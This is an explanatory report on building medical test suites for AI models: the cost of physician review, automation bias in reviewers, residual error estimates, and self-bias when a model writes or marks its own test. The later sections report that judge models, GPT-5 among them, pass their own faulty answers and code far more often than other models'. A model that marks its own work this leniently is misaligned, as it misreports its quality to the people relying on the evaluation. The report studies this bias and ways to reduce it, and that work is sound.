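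Hisada and colleagues budgeted an hour of physician time per case, with 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each reviewer. The physicians' pay came to about 11,000 yen per case, or roughly 840 yen per finished rubric point. To measure the effect of the review, Hisada and colleagues had a model judge mark the same answers with the raw translation of the rubric and with the reviewed version. On reworded points, 17.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge marked unchanged points twice. The order of the 18 tested models stayed much the same, so a builder who only wanted a ranking would gain little by paying for the review.

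The formula doesn't account for errors that reviewers miss, because the yield counts every item they accepted, including defective ones. A careless reviewer who approved every GPT-3.5 pair would lower the cost per "usable" pair to $1.21. If 10% of the accepted pairs were defective, each sound pair would cost $10.34 instead of $9.31. Even the higher figure understates the problem, because the builder doesn't know which pairs to remove.

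A second reviewer would catch some of those errors. If two people reviewed each pair and the yields stayed the same, ideal pairs would cost about $18.60 each from GPT-3.5 and about $22.30 from the students, so the model's cost advantage would shrink from 45% to 17%. Fewer pairs would probably satisfy both reviewers, which would raise both costs. Sending physicians only the items on which several models disagree costs less but leaves the other items unreviewed.

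The formula also omits work other than the review itself, such as writing instructions, running a pilot and settling disputes. The amount of this work depends little on the number of cases, so it adds the most per case in small suites like the Japanese one, which has 79 cases.

Upkeep can cost more than all of this over the life of a suite. *LiveClin* will have to pay for physicians' review twice a year, each time it replaces its questions. Even a suite that keeps its questions needs further checks when the guidelines change, as NICE's heart-failure advice did in September 2025.

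## Does seeing the model's draft make reviewers miss its errors?

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency to let a first suggestion, from any source, influence a later judgement. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so a colleague's draft might mislead a reviewer about as much as a model's.

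### Checking a draft and answering a question

A doctor asked how to treat a patient with heart failure has to think about which drugs the patient can tolerate. A reviewer who reads the draft answer "an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker" can recognise two standard treatments and approve it, even if the question mentions a history of angioedema, which makes ACE inhibitors unsafe. To catch the error, she has to work out most of the answer herself.

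Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps more with some medical tasks than others. If a program marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the review of test items well. Comparing a dose with the source passage is like looking at the marked spot, while deciding whether a treatment plan is complete is closer to making a diagnosis.

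*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because nothing prompted her. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she approves an invented dosing interval, and an error of omission when she approves a rubric that never mentions blood tests. High workload, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and a reviewer with more than a thousand drafts to read may face all three.

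### What wrong advice does to doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant trial of physicians, which was run in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

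Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores average all six cases and the whole loss came from the three with faulty advice, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each of those three.

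Some of that loss may have come from having less help rather than from automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so even a physician who spotted and ignored all three errors would have had less help than that group. The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't remove the effect, but it can't show whether the training reduced it because there was no untrained group.

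Experience gives reviewers some protection against missing a model's errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

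| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the table doesn't show how they would have rated the 12 images on their own. Sánchez also points out that the system was simulated, no patient was at risk, and an error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. For test items, though, 30% is plausible, since some of the published error rates for drafts are higher.

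Very experienced readers were the least affected by AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans with and without AI findings. Without the AI findings, inexperienced readers called scans unremarkable in 63.3% of readings, but this fell to 23.3% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't rule out a small effect on experts.

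Readers can also miss what the AI missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten NHS breast-screening readers who examined images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The equivalent in a test suite would be a rubric point missing from the model's draft. A physician writing the rubric herself might have included it, but nothing in the draft draws attention to the gap.

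### Editing drafts and correcting labels

Studies of clinicians editing text are closer to the review of test items. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

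Edited text also tends to stay close to the draft. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, edited a model's drafts for the same cases. On a 0-to-1 scale of textual overlap, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the note the same physician had written earlier.

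That is a clear sign of anchoring, but it did little harm here because the drafts were good. Three other physicians, who didn't know which text was which, rated the unedited drafts slightly more correct (4.45 out of 5) than the edited versions (4.38), and both more correct than the handwritten notes (4.20). One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed this error, but the least experienced one left it in.

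Time pressure may make the problem worse. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited drafts of hospital-stay summaries, some written by a model and others by physicians. Senior physicians judged that the edited model drafts contained more invented content, by about one point on a ten-point scale, though most of the inventions were minor.

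Experiments with paid annotators are larger and better controlled, but their tasks are less medical. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators to label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as reasons for vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided which labels applied. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the labels.

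Suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels against the human ones with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing labels. The score was 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The annotators were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident and agreed with each other more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. High agreement between two reviewers who have read the same draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is right.

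These themes have no objectively correct labels, and the annotators were not experts. But in *The LLM Effect* by Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), four policy specialists labelling interview transcripts also agreed with more of the model's labels when they had seen them (71.4%) than when they had not (44.0%). Unlike the paid annotators, they worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, which may mean that they read less carefully.

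In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value above it that had supposedly been extracted by AI. Participants had to say whether the value was correct. The first three values were either all right or all wrong. Only the remaining seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong. The source stayed on the screen, so anyone could check.

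Participants caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of mistyped values and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of values that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure. They could also be too suspicious of correct values. In one table, only 21% accepted the correct value, which looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction in emissions reporting.

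A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Clinicians might respond differently to a larger sum, but a bonus can't help people who don't know the rule. The quality of the first three values made no difference either. When participants had to supply the right value for anything they rejected, they rejected fewer wrong values but also fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. People who were sceptical about AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

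### The missing experiment

These studies concern diagnosis, image reading, clinical writing or labelling. No published experiment appears to have compared how clinicians review the same medical test items with and without seeing a model's draft answer, so the rates at which reviewers accept model drafts in real test suites are hard to interpret. For example, specialists adopted 80.7% of the model's proposals in the Japanese version of HealthBench, which could be because the proposals were good, because seeing them anchored the specialists' judgment, or both.

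The closest study is probably *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). A model, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed the records of 277 patients for problems with their medicines. One experienced clinician then decided what was wrong while looking at the model's output, much as a reviewer decides whether a stored answer is correct. The clinician agreed with the model in 95.7% of cases about whether the patient had a problem.

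To estimate anchoring, the researchers ran the model ten times per patient. A clinician uninfluenced by the output on the screen should agree with a fresh run about as often as with the original. The researchers calculated from how often the model repeated its verdicts that agreement should have been 87.8%. They call the gap of 7.9 points the minimum effect of anchoring. "Minimum" is too strong, because the calculation applies the same repeat rates to easy and difficult patients. The cases on which the clinician and the model agreed were probably clearer than average, and the model would repeat itself more often on those.

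The 59 patients the model passed are more revealing. The clinician found no problem in any of them, yet when the model reassessed patients it had initially passed, it raised a concern 37% of the time, which would be about 22 of the 59. Many of those concerns may have been false alarms, but the clinician would probably have agreed with at least one if they had been on the screen.

In the same review, the clinician judged the model's full output, including its proposed changes to treatment, entirely correct for only 130 patients (46.9%). Anchoring seems to have left the clinician able to criticize what the model wrote, but perhaps less able to notice what it left out.

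### How many errors remain after review

A builder can estimate the residual error rate, the share of accepted items that are still faulty, from three quantities. Let d be the draft error rate, c the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch, and w the share of sound drafts that they wrongly reject. Reviewers let through d(1 − c) faulty drafts and (1 − d)(1 − w) sound ones, so

residual error rate = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − w)]

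Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty drafts and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. If they remove every draft they reject, 60 faulty and 760 sound drafts remain, so 7.3% of the finished suite is faulty. If they repair those drafts instead, all 1,000 remain and 6% are faulty, provided every repair works and no needless edit spoils a sound item.

The table shows how much the result depends on the detection rate. It assumes that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound drafts. Most of the detection rates come from the studies above, but no study has shown that they apply to test items.

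| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Residual rate if 20% of drafts are faulty | Residual rate if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | Mistyped values, Beck and colleagues | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 70% | The example above | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| 33.4% | Faulty replies to patients, PcMED Project | 14.9% | 3.6% |
| 31% | Broken rules, Beck and colleagues | 15.4% | 3.7% |

Better drafts help even if the reviewers don't improve. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors when 5% of drafts are faulty leaves a cleaner suite than one who catches 82% when 20% are faulty. This assumes that a reviewer's catch rate stays the same as drafts improve, but reviewers may well become less careful when nearly every draft is right.

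A high rejection rate does not prove the review worked. In the example, reviewers reject 18% of all drafts. If they had picked that 18% at random, c and w would both be 18%, and the suite would be as faulty as the drafts. The errors that survive also differ from the ones reviewers remove. Suppose half of the faulty drafts had obvious slips, and reviewers caught 82% of these, while the other half broke a rule that takes expertise to apply, and reviewers caught 31% of those. Nearly four-fifths of the surviving errors would then be of the second kind.

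A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently caught 70% of faulty drafts and wrongly rejected 5% of sound ones, and either could reject an item, the residual rate would fall from 7.3% to 2.4%. But the same fluent draft can mislead both reviewers. If the second caught only 30% of the faulty drafts the first had missed, the rate would fall only to 5.5%.

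### What might help

Showing the source passage beside each claim is easy and should help reviewers catch invented doses and misquoted thresholds. It isn't enough by itself, because participants in the emissions experiment had the source in view and still missed most of the errors they could catch only by applying a rule. A highlighted sentence could also draw the reviewer's attention away from exceptions elsewhere in the guideline, such as the one for angioedema. A builder could show the neighbouring recommendations too, or ask the reviewer to find the supporting sentence before revealing the model's citation.

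The reviewer can also answer the question before seeing the stored answer. In the audit of MedCalc-Bench, physicians recalculated scores without seeing the stored values. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts in several languages, reveals the model's labels only after annotators have recorded their own, to avoid anchoring. Seeing the model's labels afterwards is still useful, because unaided people overlook things too. In several cases the model found labels that the annotators had missed.

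Evidence is mixed on having reviewers answer before they see the model's draft. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the task took no longer. In the formula, answering first may raise both c and w, in which case a builder would catch more faulty items but lose more good ones.

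*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 clinicians on diagnosis and found that it mattered little whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with traditional resources. If the AI is usually right, being drawn towards its opinion does little damage on average. But a reviewer of test items is there to catch the cases in which the model is wrong.

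Blind answering suits questions with short, definite answers. It is harder to use for management plans, because two physicians could write different plans that are both acceptable, and someone would then have to decide whether the difference matters. For long rubrics, the reviewer could instead list the three or four things a good answer must contain before opening the draft. This takes a minute or two and is meant to catch the omissions that are hardest to notice after seeing a list that looks complete.

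The review form can also be changed. If rejecting a draft requires a written correction and accepting it takes one click, tired reviewers have a reason to accept. Asking for a short justification for either choice would remove that difference, although nobody seems to have tested this on clinicians.

Planted errors don't prevent automation bias, but they measure it. The builder mixes some deliberately spoiled items into the review queue, along with some that experts have already confirmed as sound, and removes both afterwards. The spoiled items give c and the sound ones give w. If q is the share of ordinary drafts that reviewers reject, then q = dc + (1 − d)w, and so

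d = (q − w) / (c − w)

In the example, q is 18%, which gives (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.20, the original draft error rate. The builder can therefore estimate the residual error rate without a second full review.

A small number of planted items gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted items, the detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If 20% of drafts are faulty and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound ones, the share of accepted drafts that are faulty could be from 4.8% to 10.3%.

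The planted errors must also resemble the ones the drafting model makes. A builder who plants only mistyped doses would probably measure something like the 82% for mistyped values, though most errors in real drafts may be missing exceptions. The best planted items are probably the same model's faulty drafts that earlier reviewers caught, but these leave out the kinds of error that every earlier reviewer missed.

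## Does a test suite favour the model that wrote it?

A model that drafts a medical test suite can gain an advantage on it in three ways. It may write questions on topics it handles well, or in wording that suits it. If it writes the answer key, any mistake it makes there and repeats when tested will count as correct. If it marks the answers, it may score its own too highly.

Suppose a model drafts an answer key that recommends an ACE inhibitor for a patient with a history of angioedema, and the reviewers miss the error. When tested, that model will probably give the same answer and score full marks, while a better model that avoids the drug loses them. A clinician who corrects the key removes that advantage but doesn't change which topics the model chose or how strictly it marks.

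### Measuring the advantage

A high score on its own test doesn't prove that a model has an unfair advantage, because the test may be easy or the model may be good. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, define self-bias in a way that allows for both. They compare the model with a group of reference models that take the same test:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

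They then compare the model's own test with a trusted one, for which people wrote the questions and answers:

self-bias = relative score on own test − relative score on trusted test

Say a model scores 84% on a medical test it wrote, and the reference models average 70%. On a test written by physicians, the model scores 66% and the reference models average 60%.

- own test: 84 / 70 = 1.20
- trusted test: 66 / 60 = 1.10
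- self-bias: 1.20 − 1.10 = 0.10

The model scores 18 points higher on its own test, mostly because that test is easier for all the models. With its usual 10% lead over the others, it would have scored 77%, so writing the test added 7 points to its score.

This estimate of self-bias depends on the quality of the trusted test. If a model has memorised the human-written questions, its relative score on them is too high, so its self-bias is underestimated. This also lowers the other models' relative scores on the trusted test, so their self-bias is overestimated. Yuan and colleagues found signs of memorisation in two of their seven models on the mathematics test and in four on a test of language understanding. Models may also have memorised medical licensing questions, so measuring self-bias in a medical suite would require fresh questions from physicians.

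### Why the answer key matters most

The seven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a test in both subjects and took all the others' tests. To find the source of any advantage, Yuan and colleagues let the models supply one part of a test at a time. In one version, a model wrote the answers to questions that people had written. To measure the effect of question choice alone, they needed people to reword and answer the models' questions. This was impractical on that scale, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead.

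| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Only the answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The separate effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but the answers clearly matter most.

Suppose one model picks option A on a two-option question 80% of the time, and another picks it 40% of the time. Each writes an answer key and later answers the question again independently. The first model agrees with its own key 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and the second 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%, for an average of 60%. Each agrees with the other's key 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over a group of models, agreement with one's own key is never lower than agreement with keys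 drawn from the whole group.

This calculation does not depend on which option is correct. But if the answer keys are nearly always right, models can score well only by answering correctly, and little of the advantage remains. In the *SILENCER* mathematics tests, o3-mini judged about 12% of the original answer keys wrong. A medical suite with far fewer wrong keys should give the model that drafted it a much smaller advantage of this kind. For example, reviewers corrected only 1.3% of the answers in the discharge-summary suite that Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted.

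### Using several writers

*SILENCER* addresses this bias by having several models write the test. The models combine their lists of topics before they start, reword one another's questions, and reconsider their own answers after seeing the others' answers. A program then pools the questions, taking more from the models whose tests give results closest to those of the pooled test.

| Version of the test | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
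|---|---|---|---|
| One writer | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| One writer, with shared topics, rewording and revised answers | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Several writers, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Several writers, pooled with weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

(The first row differs from the earlier figures because this experiment used a larger group of reference models.)

Pooling accounts for more than half of the drop in every subject. Some of its effect is dilution, since a model that wrote a seventh of the questions has an author's advantage on only a seventh of the test. When the pool gave writers equal weight, self-bias was 0.031 with three writers and 0.008 with seven. Pooling also brought results closer to those from human-written tests. In mathematics, the correlation between models' scores on the two kinds of test rose from 0.79 to 0.94. The whole procedure uses about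 30% more tokens, which cost little compared with physicians' time.

The near-zero averages make the pooled test look slightly fairer than it is. Because the scores are relative, the test can overrate some writers and underrate others, and these errors can cancel out in the average. Pooling also doesn't correct a mistake that all the writers make. If every drafting model overlooked the same exception in a guideline, the suite would favour all of them over a model that knew about it.

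### When the writer also marks the answers

Some builders also use the model that wrote the questions as the model judge. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues studied this at Google with machine translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written each text marked its translations. The table gives the average rank, where 1 is best and ties are possible.

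| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on the other two, so anyone choosing a translator would see Claude ranked first or last depending on which model had built the test.

Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two. For Claude that is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55. A negative number means the model's own test favours it; *SILENCER* uses the opposite sign. The formula doesn't compare against a trusted test, so it would also count any unfairness towards Claude in the tests by Gemini and GPT.

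To separate the roles of writing the texts and marking the translations, Xu and colleagues had an independent scoring program mark translations of the models' texts. They also had the models mark translations of texts that people had written.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Marked the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
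| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing the texts and from marking compound. All three models showed more self-bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the texts. But Gemini and GPT showed even more when they only marked. Xu and colleagues caution that the marking figures aren't directly comparable because the texts were different. Only Claude's results clearly suggest that doing both jobs produces more self-bias than doing either one.

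The advantage a model gets from writing the test seems to come partly from a lack of variety in its texts. The prompts specified different topics, lengths and styles, yet each model's texts in Aymara and Bemba resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even across topics. Some texts broke down into repetitions of the same few words, which happened in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Gemini was somewhat better than the other two at turning its own broken texts into normal English, which gave it an advantage on its own test.

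The advantage shrank when Xu and colleagues kept only the quarter of each model's texts that least resembled the rest. When the independent program did the marking, Gemini's self-bias was −0.17 on these texts and −0.24 on the most repetitive quarter. Claude's figures were 0.05 and −0.21. Choosing varied texts helped less when the models also did the marking. It made no significant difference for GPT, and Claude's self-bias was still −0.60.

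Self-bias was also weaker when the models wrote in English, where their text is more varied. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with open-ended chat questions, where self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude in English and Korean. But GPT's was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba (−0.22), so limited fluency can't be the whole explanation.

Repetitive questions are probably less of a problem in medical suites, because most are in widely used languages and their source passages provide some variety. Another translation result may apply more directly. Texts became easier to translate when the models wrote a reference translation along with each one. On Gemini's Bemba texts, the independent program's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A medical drafting model also usually writes the question and answer together, and may tend to write questions it can answer.

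### Does a rubric keep the marker honest?

A judge has less freedom when marking a rubric point than when giving an overall mark, so rubrics might leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using twelve models that marked their own and one another's answers. Physicians wrote the rubrics for one of the test sets, HealthBench, so any advantage a model gives its own answers there comes from the marking.

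They measured how often each judge passed a point that the answer had failed, and divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge was equally lenient with both sets of answers. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of the failed points in its own answers and 5.4% of those in the unrelated models' answers, a ratio of 1.54.

After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 on HealthBench, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, by nearly 11. By contrast, the two Llama 4 models were stricter with their own answers than with other models' (ratios of 0.71 and 0.80) and showed no strong preference for each other. The two Claude 4.5 models also had ratios below 1 (0.90 and 0.93), although the second was not clearly different from 1.

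Self-preference may not explain all of Gemma's 11 points. Gemma was the least accurate judge and passed about half of the points that failed on the reference marks. Such leniency helps weak models most, because they have more failed points to pass. But the Llama models scored even lower than Gemma 3 4B on the reference marks, and Gemma overrated them by less than 2 points. It also overrated the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points.

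The reference marks in this comparison came from a majority vote of five models, not from physicians. The five included at least one model from every family in the study, which would hide some favouritism. When Pombal and colleagues removed models from a judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67, and that of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

Precise criteria don't stop a model from favouring its own work. In a set of programming tasks, judges read code and decided whether it passed each test, and running the code showed whether they were right. When code failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed it 38.0% of the time if the code was its own and only 1.9% of the time if it came from unrelated models. The mistakes in its own code were probably harder to spot, but it still favoured itself heavily in most comparisons of equally difficult cases. Replacing GPT-5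 with a panel of five judges reduced the ratio between the two error rates from 20 to about 4.

On HealthBench, self-preference was strongest in conversations about communication, emergency referrals and global health. It affected penalties slightly more than rewards. A test builder who can't afford to have physicians mark every answer could at least have them check the marking in these conversations and any penalties.

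*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Four of five models marked their own answers between 7.9 and 16.3 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own 4.4 points lower. Difficulty can't explain the gaps, because the marks being compared were for the same answers. General leniency could explain some of the gaps, because this study did not subtract it, whereas Pombal and colleagues did.

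Judge models also favoured other models from their own family in five of the six pairings that Philipp and colleagues tested, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. Marking with a different model from the same family is therefore a weak safeguard. In the suite based on *BMJ Best Practice*, Gemini models wrote the scenarios, took the test and marked the answers, so favouritism could have arisen by all three routes.

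### Six models write a medical exam for each other

Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model has an advantage on medical questions it wrote. For the exam, MedEvalArena, six models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking) wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in the style of American specialist exams. The mix of specialties matched that of American physicians. The models received a specialty and instructions, but no source passage.

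The same six models then judged every question. A question was accepted if at least four of them found it logically sound and at least four rated its medical accuracy 3 or more out of 5. The judges could reject a question because its stored answer was wrong or because several options were defensible. They accepted 94.8% of GPT-5.1's questions and 46.0% of DeepSeek's. Each model kept writing until it had 50 accepted questions, and all six then took the full exam of 300.

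Five physicians answered a sample of 90 questions, 15 from each writer, without knowing which model had written them. They scored 85.6% and flagged 17 questions that seemed inaccurate or illogical. Only one of the 17 was flagged by more than one physician. Another physician, who had access to the AI search tool OpenEvidence, reviewed all 17 and upheld the stored answer every time. This is encouraging, but it depends on one person's judgment, and nobody reviewed the unflagged questions in the same way.

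The models' total scores ranged from 85.7% to 91.7%, and Prem and colleagues found no sign that models did better on questions they had written themselves (P = 0.22). But the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Each model answered only 50 of its own questions, and a score of 44 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 94%. The P value also comes from a test for any unusual pattern across all 36 pairings of writer and test-taker, which is less sensitive than a test focused on the six pairings of a model with its own questions.

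If the advantage really was small, the judging may explain why. In *SILENCER*, most of the self-bias came from errors in the answer key, and a vote among six models should remove many of those. Having six writers also limits how much any one of them can gain overall.

The judging may have created a different advantage, shared by all six models. Four of them were significantly more likely to give a question the top accuracy rating if they could answer it correctly, and for Claude the difference was 33 percentage points. The models averaged 98.3% on the questions that every judge gave top marks, compared with 88.5% on nearly the full exam. Although the actual filter was much looser than requiring top marks from every judge, it could still have removed sound questions that most of the panel got wrong. Comparisons among the six would still be fair, but a physician or a model from outside the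 panel might be at a disadvantage.

A builder who left each model's own questions out of its score would have to adjust the scores for difficulty before comparing the models, because some models wrote harder questions than others. The models averaged 96.3% on Gemini's questions and 84.3% on Claude's, so leaving them out would remove easier questions from Gemini's score and harder ones from Claude's.

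### What clinician review can remove

Clinicians can correct wrong answers, which were the largest source of self-bias in *SILENCER*. In the earlier example, the model gained 7 points from writing the test. If the proportions *SILENCER* found in mathematics applied, correcting every wrong answer would leave an advantage of about 2 to 3 points from the choice and wording of the questions. This is a rough guess, because the subject was not medicine and o3-mini took the place of human reviewers.

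Real reviewers also miss errors, and the drafting model may well repeat the surviving ones when it takes the test.

Review has much less effect on the choice of questions. Rejecting an item changes the mix of topics slightly, but clinicians normally see only what the model wrote. If the model writes no questions about stopping a drug, they can approve every item without the suite ever testing it. Review may not change the wording much either. In the newer discharge-summary suite, clinicians left nearly all of Gemini's questions as they were. The drafting model's choice of content can also remain in the reference answers and rubrics when clinicians find nothing wrong with it.

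Reviewing the test items doesn't correct bias in the model that marks the answers. Even if a physician approves a perfect rubric, GPT-5 may be too generous when it applies that rubric to its own answers. To correct this bias, builders need a judge from an unrelated model family, a mixed panel of judges, or physicians who mark at least a sample of the answers.

None of these studies compared a model's advantage on the same medical suite before and after clinicians reviewed it. Yuan and colleagues used another model instead of people for the review, and the physicians in MedEvalArena upheld every answer they reviewed, which left no corrected answers for a comparison.

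A direct test of how clinician review affects self-bias would be fairly simple to design. Several models would draft items from the same guideline passages, and clinicians would review them while the builder kept the original drafts. All the models would then answer the original items, the reviewed items, and a new set of questions from physicians as the trusted benchmark. A judge model from an unrelated family would mark any free-text answers. The effect of the review would be the difference in self-bias between the original and reviewed items.

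The main obstacle is the number of questions needed. Prem and colleagues estimate that detecting a 3-point difference between models would take about 3,000 questions, or 500 from each of six writers, and clinicians would have to review them all.

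## How do model-written answers and rubrics differ from clinicians' own?

A model-written reference answer can contain no false statements and still differ from the one a clinician would have written. The model chooses which facts to include, how much to write, how cautious to be and, when the source passage doesn't specify, which country's practice to follow. A reviewer who only corrects errors leaves most of these choices unchanged.

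### Habits that survive a fact-check

Defaulting to American practice is the best documented of these habits. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave seven Gemini models both the American and the international versions of their 731 scenarios on regional differences. When the models had no guideline text to consult, they followed the relevant edition 11.1 percentage points more often in the American versions. Some answers used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, but applied typically American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A reviewer who saw the British terms could easily assume the advice was British too.

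The gap fell to 5.4 points when the models had the right edition in the prompt. A drafting model normally has its source passage, so its answers should be less American than the first figure suggests. They can still default to American practice on points the passage doesn't cover, such as when to refer a patient. The same models also often gave superseded advice. On average, they followed newly revised recommendations 70.9% of the time, and 15 points more often when they had the revised text.

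Models also tend to be cautious. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared them with physicians on whether a patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or needed tests or a referral. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Qwen2.5-32B escalated less than several other models on self-care decisions, but its advice was much more often harmful in some versions of the cases.

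Evidence on whether models order more tests than clinicians is mixed. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the small open model gpt-oss-20b suggested PET-CT scans for several cancer patients and never recommended palliative treatment. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a 2026 cost comparison in which models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did, at a higher projected cost.

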